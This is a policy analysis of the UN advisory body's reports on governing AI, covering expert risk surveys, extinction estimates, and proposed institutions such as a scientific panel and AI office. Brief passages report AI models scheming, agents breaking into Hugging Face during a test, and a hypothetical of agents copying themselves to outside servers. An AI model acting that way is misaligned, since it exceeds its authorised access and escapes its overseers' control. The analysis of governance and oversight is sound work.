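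The Asia-Pacific respondents are a better test because they were not more worried in general than the Western group. Their overall concern was lower, at 3.79 against 3.93, and both groups averaged 3.65 across the 14 areas. Yet the Asia-Pacific respondents rated autonomous actions 3.31 on average. Africans averaged 3.32 and Latin Americans 3.33, so three regions with quite different levels of overall concern gave this area nearly the same rating, well above the Western one. The Eastern European average was lower, at 2.85, but 13 people are too few to support any conclusion.

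The gap between the Western group and everyone else is probably not due to chance. Given how widely the answers varied, it is about two and a half times the difference that two random samples of this size would typically produce. For the Asia-Pacific respondents alone, the gap is a little under twice the typical difference. These figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the samples were not random and a few odd results are to be expected when comparing 14 areas.

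Coming from outside the Western group is also an unreliable proxy for coming from a poor country. Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states all belong to the Asia-Pacific group, and 38 of the 173 respondents from outside the Western group lived in a Western group country. Respondents from outside the Western group saw loss of control as a problem for them too, but autonomous actions still came thirteenth of the 14 risks they rated.

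The gaps stand out for inaccurate information in critical fields, unintended autonomous actions, and corporate use that harms customers. One possible reason is that experts in countries that import their AI worry about all three because their governments can neither inspect the systems nor put much pressure on the companies that make them. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit the low rating for interactions among AI systems especially well.

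### Concern, probability and the 18-month horizon

The envoy's office asked experts how concerned they were about each harm, which mixes how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. It did not ask about likelihood or severity separately. A respondent who thought a small harm almost certain and another who thought an enormous harm barely possible could both have answered 4, and they would appear to agree in the chart. None of the 14 areas mentioned extinction or set a threshold for deaths or damage.

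The time horizon matters even more. A respondent who believed that AI had a one in ten chance of ending human civilisation by 2050 could still have answered "slightly concerned" if she expected no such catastrophe before November 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how much experts' answers can depend on the date they are asked about. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. If AI progressed slowly, the median estimate was 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If it progressed rapidly, the median estimates were 1 per cent and 10 per cent. The estimates therefore varied more than a hundredfold, depending on the date and the pace of progress.

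The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Accidents ranked higher when the question set a threshold for severity and a longer horizon.

In a separate questionnaire in early 2024, UN staff asked people in government, universities, business and civil society to judge the likelihood and impact of global risks of all kinds, and how those risks interact (United Nations, 2024). The International Institute for Sustainable Development appears to describe the results in *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. The top risks were AI and other frontier technology for the years to 2031, a new pandemic for 2032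 to 2039, and an event in space after that.

The published Pulse Check charts also leave out respondents who answered "don't know" or "no opinion", without giving their number. That group could be large on the question of loss of control. Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause humanity's downfall before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some said too little was known to give an estimate. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent, while others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak.

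The members described the poll as horizon-scanning and its results as a "snapshot", but a reader could easily take the bottom of the chart as a list of risks that experts had dismissed.

### Surveys that ask about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of the technology since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. That survey had eight times as many respondents as the poll that the United Nations billed as the "most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise" on AI risks.

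One of their questions was about the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a one in ten chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Virginia Dignum, the member of the advisory body who had opposed the pause, was the associate editor for the journal version of the paper, but that doesn't mean she shares the respondents' fears.

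AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024, seven months after the Pulse Check, and published the results in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 authors and analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. About a quarter of respondents put the probability at 25 per cent or more.

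The same researchers also rated how worrying various developments would be over the next thirty years, and their ranking looks much like the UN's. AI that makes false information easier to spread ranked highest, with 83 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In the Pulse Check, the corresponding figures were 78 per cent for information integrity and 42 per cent for autonomous actions.

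A group of experts can rank loss of control near the bottom of its concerns while its median member gives AI a one in ten chance of ending or permanently disempowering humanity. The low ranking in the UN poll is therefore weak evidence that its respondents thought catastrophe unlikely. People rating their concerns seem to give a lot of weight to what they expect to see happen, and false information is already here. If they ranked by expected harm instead, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would come far above false information.

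Extinction ranks even lower when researchers can write their own answers. Portfolio mentions another study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about their main concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk.

The AI Impacts figures also have weaknesses. Nine in ten invitees did not reply, and those who did may have had stronger views. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to. Writing conference papers on machine learning does not make someone good at forecasting humanity's future. AI Impacts thinks critics have underestimated its method, and replied to them in its *FAQ*.

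The answers also vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 per cent for a December 2024 survey that is apparently the same one, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". The median of 10 per cent is not a consensus, but his conclusion is a little too strong, since three quarters of the respondents gave at least 1 per cent, which would be alarming for any other technology.

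Results also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public event at Harvard where the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. People who attend an event about existential risk are not typical. The contacts of a UN office were not typical either, though they may have been biased in the opposite direction.

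One question about the probability of extinction would have made the Pulse Check far more useful. Half its respondents came from outside the Western group, so the answers could have shown whether the regional gap on autonomous actions extended to extinction. They could also have given the members a number to debate, instead of a ranking that each camp could explain away.

### What had happened by November 2025

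The 18 months covered by the poll ended in November 2025. According to a Bloomberg analysis that Insider.gr summarised in Greek, AI models showed worrying tendencies, including scheming, for most of the two years before September 2026. Scheming fits the questionnaire's description of deceptive actions by AI agents, so the evidence in this area grew during the 18 months. But most public attention went to AI's economic promise and economic dangers, and the people who predicted disaster seemed to be losing the argument.

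The most prominent case of interactions among AI systems came too late to count. In July 2026, eight months after the survey's time horizon ended, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. Investigators later found that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated with one another.

None of this proves the respondents right or wrong, because they rated their concern and made no forecasts. Those who gave the two areas low ratings could reasonably say that they were asked about the period to November 2025, which passed without a disaster of either kind on the scale they might have feared. A government that put off both problems because of their answers would have had less than two years from the final report's publication before hundreds of agents attacked a company that had no part in the test.

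## How the interim and final reports describe catastrophic risk

The December 2023 interim report discussed catastrophic risk more directly than the September 2024 final report. The interim report argued that AI escaping control could not be ruled out, and that the world therefore needed ways to detect and respond to emergencies. The final report described extinction as a fear that some people had expressed to the advisory body, and left emergency powers for a time when the risks might become "more acute".

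### Risk in the interim report

The advisory body's members wrote the United Nations' interim report, which has 83 numbered paragraphs, in about two months. They looked at risk from three angles. They started with faults in the technology, such as bias and invented facts, then turned to harmful uses and the ways people come to depend on machines. They asked who was vulnerable only after that.

Paragraph 29 is about "larger safety issues", mostly weapons. The members cited credible evidence that armies were making more use of AI-enabled systems with autonomous functions, and warned that a new arms race might be under way. They called it a red line for machines to target and harm people autonomously. In the last sentence, they wrote that "there is also concern" about AI that nobody could control or contain, which might become "an existential threat to humanity", and added in brackets that people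 debate whether and how to assess such threats. They didn't say who was concerned or whether they shared the concern.

The report is firmer in paragraph 70, which comes much later, in a passage about institutions rather than in the chapter on risks. It states that AI models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to get, and that the even greater danger of "rogue AI escaping control" cannot be ruled out. Neither statement has a parenthetical note about debates.

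The members admitted that there was no consensus on how to assess or address AI's risks, but wrote that scientific uncertainty should not lead to "governance paralysis". They invoked the precautionary principle, as Yoshua Bengio had when he explained why he signed the pause letter. They applied it to AI risks in general, though it matters most for extreme ones, which have no track record.

*Governing AI for Humanity* also warns against too much caution. It uses the term "missed uses" for the benefits people lose as a result, such as teaching tools that never reach children without good schools.

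### The seven functions

The interim report listed seven functions that one institution or a network of them should perform, but it did not propose an institution. It ordered the functions by "hardness", roughly how much authority a body would need over states and companies. A separate table broke the work into 15 smaller tasks, with an estimate of how long each would take to set up.

| Function | What it would involve | Time to set up |
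|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is heading | Independent expert reviews about every six months, similar to the IPCC's | 6–12 months |
| 2. Make national rules compatible | A global framework based on international norms | 6–24 months |
| 3. Harmonise standards, safety and risk management | Links between national AI safety institutes, shared measures of environmental impact | 12–24 months |
| 4. Help countries develop and use AI | Rules on liability, disputes and testing across borders | 12–24 months |
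| 5. Share talent, data and computing power | Pooled research, with the European physics laboratory CERN as a model | 12–24 months |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | Information sharing, an emergency capacity, off-switches | 36 months |
| 7. Secure compliance with agreed norms | Binding or voluntary rules, reporting by states, verification | 24–36 months |

One task under the first function, more ambitious than the table suggests, was for experts to rate "existing and upcoming AI models" on a scale from untenable to low or no risk. To rate an upcoming model, they would have needed to see it, or at least the company's test results, before release. The members thought governments could set this up within a year, and wanted "arrangements with companies" on access to information.

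The members used the passage on rogue AI and weapons of mass destruction to argue for the sixth function. They also pointed to attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and bots that spread harmful information fast enough to damage markets. The members concluded that "capabilities must be created at a global level" to monitor such dangers, report them and respond quickly.

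The advisory body's members suggested macroprudential regulation as one model, in which central banks watch for weaknesses in the whole financial system as well as in single banks. A "techno-prudential" version for AI would presumably look for problems such as thousands of hospitals and banks relying on the same AI system, so that one fault would hit them all at once. For reporting incidents, the members looked to the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and the World Health Organization's on disease outbreaks.

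The emergency capacity was to include "off-switches", which the members did not explain. To switch off a model running in several countries, someone would have to know where every copy is and have authority over each operator. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, no authority could reach all the copies.

The seventh function concerns rules and compliance with them. The members were more cautious about this function, writing that they "cannot rule out" a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level. They noted that a regional AI treaty was in preparation and that governments were discussing autonomous weapons under an existing treaty on conventional arms. States could report on their own conduct, as they do in the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights, and could settle disputes in a forum inspired by the World Trade Organization. The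 members thought the UN had "unique legitimacy" to develop norms on international security, but that it should not try to be the only judge of AI.

The members estimated that the functions most important for catastrophic risk would take the longest to develop. By that estimate, an emergency capacity would not have been ready until December 2026, even if governments had started work the day the interim report came out.

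### Sorting risks by who might be harmed

The final report repeated the members' view that a complete list of AI risks for all time would be "a fool's errand". Of the interim report's three angles on risk, it kept only the last, the vulnerability-based framing, which sorts risks by who or what may be harmed. The members argued in paragraph 26 that this would shift attention from the "what" of a risk to "who" is at risk and "where", and to who should be accountable in each case.

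Box 4 of the final report groups AI risks under four headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. The interim report had six headings, which the members reduced to four. Each heading has a list of things that AI could damage, such as privacy, elections or the stability of financial systems, often with examples of how.

The members used children as their worked example. They wanted developers to assess how an AI system would affect children before offering it to them, leave out addictive features and involve children in design. They also wanted research on how AI affects children's social and emotional development over time. These proposals are useful, and a committee that started with a general heading such as "privacy risk" might not have thought of them all.

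The envoy's office also asked the experts in its May 2024 survey which groups they were particularly worried about. Of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer, 46 mentioned the global South, 43 mentioned marginalised communities, and at least two said "everyone".

### A biological attack and a loss of control

The advisory body did not apply its framework to an extreme case, such as a small group using an AI model to help make a dangerous virus and then releasing it in a large city.

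Box 4 groups risks by who or what is at risk, and the attack fits at least four of its entries, under three headings. Under individuals, it fits the entry on health, safety and security, whose examples include "interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems" as well as loneliness and self-driving cars. Under politics and society, it fits the entry on security, which mentions terrorism, and the one on different effects on children, older people and people with disabilities. Under the economy, it fits as a threat to critical infrastructure and institutions.

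The places affected would include crowded cities and countries that cannot make their own vaccines. The attackers should be held accountable first, but the company that released the model and the laboratory that sold the genetic material might share the blame.

These answers would help a government decide where to store vaccines and whom to make liable, but they would be less helpful in preventing the attack. The best chance to prevent it may come before the model's release, when an examiner can test whether the model gives dangerous help with biology. The examiner has to start with what the model can do, the "what" that the members wanted to move away from. The framework also has no measure of scale, so an outbreak that killed twelve people would go under the same entries as one that killed twelve million.

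No entry in Box 4 mentions loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions. The closest wording is "loss of human autonomy", which appears under individual dignity and agency, between surveillance and AI-assisted targeting. In that context, "autonomy" seems to mean a person's freedom to make her own decisions. Other entries, such as those on critical infrastructure and the escalation of conflicts, cover harms that an uncontrolled system might cause.

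Asking who is accountable is useful when the loss of control is limited. If a company's AI agents break into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the company should answer for it. The question is of little use if the loss of control is permanent and worldwide, because there might be no court or regulator still able to hold anyone accountable.

The envoy's office turned these categories, which are based on who is harmed, into a list of 14 areas for its survey. It added "unintended autonomous actions by AI systems" as a separate area and sorted several others by who causes the harm, whether a state, a company or a criminal. Classifying risks only by who is harmed was evidently not enough for the survey.

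### Harms that fall on everyone

Sorting risks by victim works well when a harm falls on a particular group, because the group's situation helps show how to respond. Human extinction would affect all of the roughly eight billion people alive equally, so a framework focused on the most vulnerable groups can easily leave it out.

It can also overlook people who do not exist yet. The members wrote in their summary that risks should not be "passed on to future generations", but Box 4 has no entry for future generations. In paragraph 20 they promised to consider "the commons" as well as vulnerable communities, which could have led to a heading for humanity as a whole. The closest heading to a commons in Box 4 is the environment, and its only entry is about excessive use of energy, water and materials.

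The members had good reasons for their approach. Asking who is accountable at least helps identify who should act, which a heading such as "risk to safety" does not. They complained more than once that decision makers were not held responsible for systems they did not understand. They also argued in paragraph 30 that without broad representation, policy could miss "the concerns of portions of humanity, who will nonetheless be affected".

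Catastrophes rarely harm all countries equally. A pandemic reaches every country, but places with few hospitals usually suffer more and wait longer for vaccines. Including more countries would not necessarily draw attention away from extreme risks, since experts from outside the Western group were more worried about autonomous AI than those within it.

These reasons for asking who is vulnerable are compatible with also asking what the danger is, and the members had asked both questions in the interim report. They also described the framework as "open-ended", so they could have added a heading for harms to humanity as a whole, including loss of control, without giving up anything they wanted.

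### How the final report deals with extinction

The word "extinction" appears twice in the final report, in two versions of the same passage, one in the summary (paragraphs lxiv to lxviii) and one in the last chapter before the conclusion (paragraphs 190 to 193). The members wrote that discussions about AI "often resolve into extremes". During consultations they had met people who expected boundless benefits and others who feared "darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction".

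In the summary, a footnote after "extinction" links to the Center for AI Safety's statement. At least four members of the body, including one of its co-chairs, had signed that statement. A reader who did not follow the link and recognise the names would think the members had only heard about the fear from others.

The members then declined to take sides, writing, "We do not know whether the utopian or dystopian future is more likely." A government could have good reason to prepare for extinction even if its probability is far below one half, just as a family buys fire insurance without believing that a fire is more likely than not. The members had made a similar point nine months earlier when they invoked the precautionary principle.

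The members set the document's scope by writing that they had focused on "near-term opportunities and risks, based on science and grounded in fact", but they did not define "near-term". The sentence implies that extinction is too distant or too speculative to include, though Yi Zeng, one of the members, had told the Security Council that even near-term AI could cause it.

They also looked further ahead for benefits than for risks. Their survey on risks asked about the next 18 months. In August 2024, the envoy's office asked more than 120 experts when AI would have a major positive impact, with possible answers including "within next 10 years" and "longer than 10 years / never". The members printed the results of both surveys, so readers could learn about benefits that experts expected in the 2030s, but not about dangers expected in that decade.

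The two versions of the passage differ in small ways. In the summary, the members wrote that their calculations "may change" if the risks become more acute, while the chapter has "will change", a much firmer commitment. The summary cites "chemical, biological and nuclear weapons" as a reason why countries built international controls, while the chapter has only "weapons". The chapter also omits the footnote to the statement on extinction. These differences are probably accidents of editing.

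Much earlier, in paragraph viii, the members acknowledged as their own view that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". They repeated this in paragraph 42. It would be a strong premise for an argument about loss of control, but the members used it to argue that companies and officials should be accountable and that the effects would cross borders. They did not ask what might happen if the systems became much more capable before anyone understood them.

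### Weapons and red lines

The members were much more definite about weapons. In Box 3 of the final report, they wrote that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI". They considered clear red lines around unlawful uses essential, including relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. They reported that 120 member states supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and urged governments to finish negotiating one by 2026, as Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had asked.

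Box 3 also contains the final report's most direct recommendation on catastrophic misuse. The report says that states should set up controls, lasting from a system's design to its retirement, to keep "powerful and potentially autonomous AI systems" away from criminals and terrorists. The wording suggests that the members were thinking mainly of military systems. The box contains nothing about biological weapons or the control of nuclear weapons, over which Zeng had asked that people keep the final say.

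Three of the body's "deep dives" covered peace and security, but none covered loss of control. The gap dates from the interim report, which listed ten themes and eight further subjects for the body's work, including culture, gender, finance and national security, but not the safety of advanced AI.

Two footnotes go further than the main text. In footnote 14, the members argued that any red lines would be enforceable only with worldwide support and monitoring. They also noted that a system of a given ability becomes cheaper every year, while the most advanced systems, which are "arguably the most important to control", become more expensive. Only a few organisations can afford to build the most advanced systems, so inspectors would at first have only a few places to watch. The same ability will later be within reach of many more people.

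In footnote 30, the members raised the idea of prohibiting "the development of uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems", which would be the strongest measure against loss of control in either report. They gave it as one example of what a future meeting might debate if governments wanted stricter rules, and did not say whether they supported it.

### Open and closed models

The aims of preventing catastrophic misuse and widening access conflict most directly in the debate over open models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and adapt it. A university in Dakar can retrain it in Wolof without asking permission, but a terrorist group can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot withdraw the weights once others have copied them.

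Box 9 of the final report covers the debate over open AI systems in about a page and a half. The members wrote that open systems present "both risks and opportunities", then described at length how open models encourage innovation, let outsiders check for bias and help researchers repeat one another's results. The box does not use the word "misuse" or mention weapons, crime or terrorism. "AI safety" appears in quotation marks, as a reason companies often give for keeping details secret.

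The only sign of the other side is a chart that the members borrowed from the researcher Irene Solaiman. It arranges models from fully closed to fully open, labeling the closed end "high risk control" and the open end "low risk control". The members did not explain in the text what those risks are.

They also made the confusing claim that most open-source models are available through application programming interfaces, which let users send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. Their chart separates this kind of access from downloadable models, and it includes GPT-3, which OpenAI did not publish. The difference matters a great deal for misuse, because a company can cut off a customer who asks for help with a weapon but can't do anything about a downloaded copy.

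The members recommended "meaningful openness", a middle course in which developers disclose enough about their training data for independent auditors to examine it. They asked the proposed scientific panel to coordinate work on degrees of openness. This is a sensible answer to companies that call a model open while hiding how they made it, but it does not help a government decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

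In paragraph 108 of the final report, the advisory body suggested a workshop on the "limits (if any) of open-source approaches to the most advanced forms of AI". It had been a little more careful in the interim report, where it noted that the safety of open models was still debated and called for "responsible sharing". In the final report, it wanted to include open models among the resources that all countries share and to keep powerful systems away from terrorists, but it never discussed how to do both.

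### What the members added, kept and dropped

| Subject | Interim report, December 2023 | Final report, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to humanity's survival | "Existential threat", as a concern and subject of debate | "Extinction", as a fear heard in consultations, with a link to the 2023 statement |
| AI beyond human control | Possible, and a reason to build emergency capacity | A possible reason to create an agency later |
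| Superintelligence | Not mentioned | Mentioned as a possible warning sign, absent from today's systems |
| Weapons of mass destruction | AI could make them easier to get | No such warning; an example in Box 4 and comparisons with past treaties |
| Autonomous weapons | A red line | A red line, with a call for a treaty by 2026 |
| Precautionary principle | A reason to act despite uncertainty | An item in a footnote on environmental law |
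| Rating of individual models | Within 6 to 12 months | Not among the recommendations |
| Off-switches | Within 36 months | Not mentioned |

Although the final report is weaker on some points, it adds the survey, a fuller discussion of weapons and a section on a possible agency, which contains most of its discussion of uncontrollable systems. The biggest change is in how the reports use extreme risk in their argument. The interim report of December 2023 treated it as a reason to start building an emergency capacity at once, while the final report of September 2024 treated it as something to watch for, and a reason to build more if it got worse.

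Paragraph 4 of the final report reaffirms the interim report's findings on risks, so the interim warnings about rogue AI and weapons of mass destruction formally stand. The final report does not repeat either warning.

In the interim report, the members undertook to develop their categories of vulnerability into "a risk assessment framework", but they did not finish this work. Box 4 of the final report is a longer and better organized list of categories, with no method for judging how likely or how serious any of the risks are. The members left part of the work to the proposed UN office for AI, which would prepare a "risk taxonomy", another set of categories, in its first year.

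In paragraph 50 of the final report, the advisory body's members explained why they deferred the harder functions. They said the feedback on the interim report was that monitoring, verification, emergency response and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that the case for setting them up was "not yet made". But they also reported that some of those they consulted wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth", and that the feedback had "largely confirmed" the need for the seven functions.

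The US government commented publicly on the United Nations' interim report after the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI. It called any new panels, funds or other mechanisms premature. It also doubted that a scientific panel could reach a consensus, because AI researchers disagreed even about what kind of evidence should support claims about the technology's future. That disagreement is especially deep for loss of control, and a government with this view would hardly have welcomed an emergency body founded on the possibility of rogue AI.

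The American comments may have encouraged the members to keep to risks "grounded in fact", but the members did not say so. The comments do not mention extinction, rogue AI or weapons of mass destruction. They are good evidence that a powerful government opposed new institutions, but they don't show that anyone asked the members to remove the warnings.

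## What the seven recommendations would do about catastrophic risk

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity development network, a global fund, a data framework, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six. None of these would have authority over companies or governments, so their effect on catastrophic risk would depend on what companies and governments did with better information.

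### The scientific panel

The panel would have 30 to 50 experts from different disciplines, serving voluntarily and in a personal capacity. States could nominate candidates and individuals could nominate themselves, as with the advisory body. In its final report, the advisory body suggested an initial term of three to five years, which the Secretary-General could extend after a review. The experts would meet mostly online, with perhaps two in-person plenaries a year, and form working groups on particular themes.

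The panel would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and on where scientists agree or need more evidence. Every three months, it would publish a digest on how AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals. It would also write ad hoc reports on emerging issues, "in particular the emergence of new risks" or serious gaps in governance. The ad hoc reports matter most for catastrophic risk, because a dangerous new capability could appear a month after the annual report.

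The members did not specify who could ask for an ad hoc report or how quickly the panel would have to write one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission on how to design the panel, proposed that working groups publish preliminary drafts of their reports as soon as they approved them, and release final versions after consulting a wider committee of experts. A group studying AI and biology could then issue a warning before the whole panel had agreed on the wording.

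The advisory body also wanted an annual survey of the world's experts on risk, which would help set the agenda of the policy dialogue. If the panel copied the Pulse Check's questions and short horizon, loss of control would probably rank near the bottom again and get little time at the meetings.

According to paragraph 96, the panel "would not necessarily conduct its own research". It would gather and explain other people's work, as the IPCC does for climate change. This is a cheap and sensible way to inform governments when researchers publish what they know, but some of the most important evidence on extreme risks comes from tests that companies run on their own unreleased models. The members wanted to reduce the gap in knowledge between "expensive AI labs and the rest of the world", yet they gave the panel no right to see test results or try out models.

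The comparison with climate science has other limits. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which grew out of a July 2024 expert meeting, points out that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry. The members partly agreed, listing the IPCC and the UN's committee on atomic radiation among their precedents but writing that none was a perfect fit.

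They also gave the panel a very broad field, with health care, energy, education, finance, agriculture, climate, trade and employment as examples of subjects for closer study. The panel was to use international law, including human rights law, as its "compass" for deciding which risks were relevant. An epidemic that killed millions would clearly count, since human rights law protects the right to life. But the law does not help much in weighing a small chance of such an epidemic against the near certainty of many smaller wrongs.

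*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an earlier proposal, was more specific about dangerous abilities. Its Commission on Frontier AI would assess AI's value for development, as well as "possible dual-use capabilities", which have both peaceful and harmful uses, and how to manage them. The advisory body's panel could cover these capabilities in an ad hoc report, but its mandate does not specifically mention them.

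The UN panel's broad scope had a political purpose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes researchers who advised the panel to report on benefits as well as risks so that as many states as possible would take part. Others wanted to continue a narrower project, the report on the risks of advanced AI that the British government had commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chaired. The Advisory Body asked the panel to build on that report, and the UN was later among the bodies that nominated advisers for its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The narrower project can therefore study extreme risks in depth while the UN panel brings the findings to every government, but this works only if the panel gives those findings enough space.

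The panel that governments eventually set up has no powers, but it can still be blunt. When it published its first report in July 2026, its co-chair Maria Ressa called the risks to societies, security and the human species already "too high" (UN News, 2026). The advisory body had written nothing as direct about extinction.

### The policy dialogue

The policy dialogue would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings. The members suggested that one meeting could focus on opportunities and the other on risks, so risks might be discussed in depth only once a year. Governments would present their national approaches, discuss the panel's reports, and look for ways to make their rules compatible.

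They could also choose to tell one another about serious AI incidents that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". This is the only provision for reporting incidents in the seven recommendations. It covers only incidents that have already happened and that a state agency struggled to handle, and someone must then be willing to admit this in front of rivals. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have qualified only if a government agency had found it hard to deal with.

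The wording would exclude near misses. If a company's agents copied themselves to an outside server and an engineer happened to notice in time, no state agency would have had to respond, but other developers would badly need to know. The members seem to have recognised that the definition needed work, since they proposed a workshop on thresholds for tracking and reporting incidents.

The dialogue's main advantage over other meetings is its membership. The participants in the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 changed from one meeting to the next. China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the declaration from the first summit but not the ministerial statement from Seoul six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. China's absence from the Seoul statement matters most for catastrophic risk, because an understanding on dangerous models is much less useful if it excludes one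 of the countries that build them. The UN can offer a permanent place for such talks. The advisory body's members also hoped that regular meetings would build relationships and "communication lines for times of crisis". These may be the dialogue's most practical contribution in an emergency.

### Standards and risk thresholds

The standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, and identify where new ones are needed. The main international standards bodies had adopted 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, according to the final report, but had no agreed definition of "safety". The members wanted the UN to be a clearing house where the existing bodies, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel could settle on a common language, rather than to write more standards itself.

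A shared test would help governments compare what companies report about catastrophic risks. Suppose one company reports that its model gives "no meaningful help" with biological weapons after asking it 200 written questions, and another uses the same phrase after watching beginners work with its model in a laboratory for a month. A government that reads both reports cannot tell which model is safer. The advisory body's members noted that agreed safety standards could later become the basis for monitoring and verification by an agency.

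The AI office would report to the Secretary-General, advise him, and serve as secretariat for the other bodies. The members repeatedly called it "glue". Its most important task for extreme risk is in Box 15, a list of possible functions and first-year deliverables, where the members named "the articulation of risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions" as an initial priority topic for the policy dialogues.

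The recommendations do not define "risk threshold" or "safety framework". A risk threshold is usually a level of danger or ability at which a developer has to add safeguards, delay a release or stop. A safety framework is the document in which a company or regulator sets out its thresholds, tests and responses. This passage comes closer than any other in the recommendations to the question of when somebody should stop. But articulating a threshold only means putting it into words. The office could help governments describe their thresholds and notice where they differ, but each government would still decide whether to have one.

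The members also wrote that the office should focus on civilian uses of AI. This would still cover a great deal, since most of the leading models are commercial products. However, the members described many AI technologies as "inherently 're-purposable'", and a company can sell the same model to a hospital and a defence ministry. An office limited to civilian uses could miss the military use, which is the more dangerous of the two.

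"Governing AI for Humanity" suggests borrowing staff from UN bodies such as those for telecommunications, culture, human rights, trade and development. Its examples don't include the World Health Organization or the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the two bodies that would know most about a biological attack. The Secretary-General could add them, since the list is open.

### Capacity, money and data

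The capacity development network would link training centres around the world and give researchers and entrepreneurs access to computers, data and teachers. The members wanted the training to include "risk assessments, safety testing and other governance methodologies". The global fund would pay for some of this and for a "governance stack", a shared set of tools for security and safety testing that would spare small users the cost of building their own.

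The members put the fund's needs at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated computing time and other in-kind contributions. This was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023, but it would be large for a UN fund. The Joint SDG Fund, which covers all 17 development goals, received $57.7 million in 2023, about a sixth of the lower estimate. Private donors had given it only $83,155 since 2017.

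The fund would mostly support small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language. Safety tools for these models would do little to reduce the risk from the most advanced systems, but the training could help indirectly. A country with its own skilled testers could examine a foreign model before its power companies and hospitals relied on it, and its delegates could follow a technical argument at the policy dialogue without depending on what the model's seller told them.

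*The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), an analysis by Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation that had followed the advisory body's work closely, argues that governments should build capacity for risk monitoring and common standards before widening access. Box 15 sets no such order, and the body's members hoped the fund would support its first projects within six months of starting. Delaying access to a crop-disease model would do farmers some harm and prevent no catastrophe. Global Partners Digital's advice makes more sense for the fund's proposed repository of AI models, if anyone wanted to put very capable ones in it.

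The data framework has the weakest connection to extreme risk and includes no safety testing. It would set common standards for recording where training data comes from, mainly to protect rights and help smaller companies compete. An auditor might also be able to use these records to check whether a developer had trained its model on detailed instructions for altering viruses.

### A dangerous discovery in the laboratory

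Suppose a company testing a new model before release finds that it can guide a person with a little biology training through making and spreading a lethal virus, including the practical problems that usually stop beginners. Nobody outside the company knows. National law might require the company to report the finding or delay the release, but the seven recommendations would not, even if governments adopted all of them.

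None of the recommendations would oblige the company to look for the danger, so it might never have found it. If it did, it could tell its own government, the scientific panel, the AI office or no one. The policy dialogue would be a poor place to raise the danger, because the next meeting could be months away and a dangerous ability that nobody has used is not an incident that overwhelmed a state agency. Describing the details in front of delegations, companies and campaigners would also be reckless, since it might help an attacker. The members imagined the UN as a "safe harbour" where researchers could exchange ideas. This might grow into a confidential channel, but they did not propose one.

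If the company did disclose its finding, the scientific panel could write an ad hoc report comparing it with published research and explaining to governments why it mattered. The panel could not demand access to the model, so it would have to rely on the company's account or on outside testers the company had let in. The standards exchange might identify a suitable test, and the AI office could point out which governments had set a threshold that the result would cross.

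Under the recommendations, no international body could decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. The AI office could alert the Secretary-General, who can already bring a threat to peace before the Security Council under the UN Charter. The Council can make decisions that bind states, but the United States and China each have a veto, and UN News reports that companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

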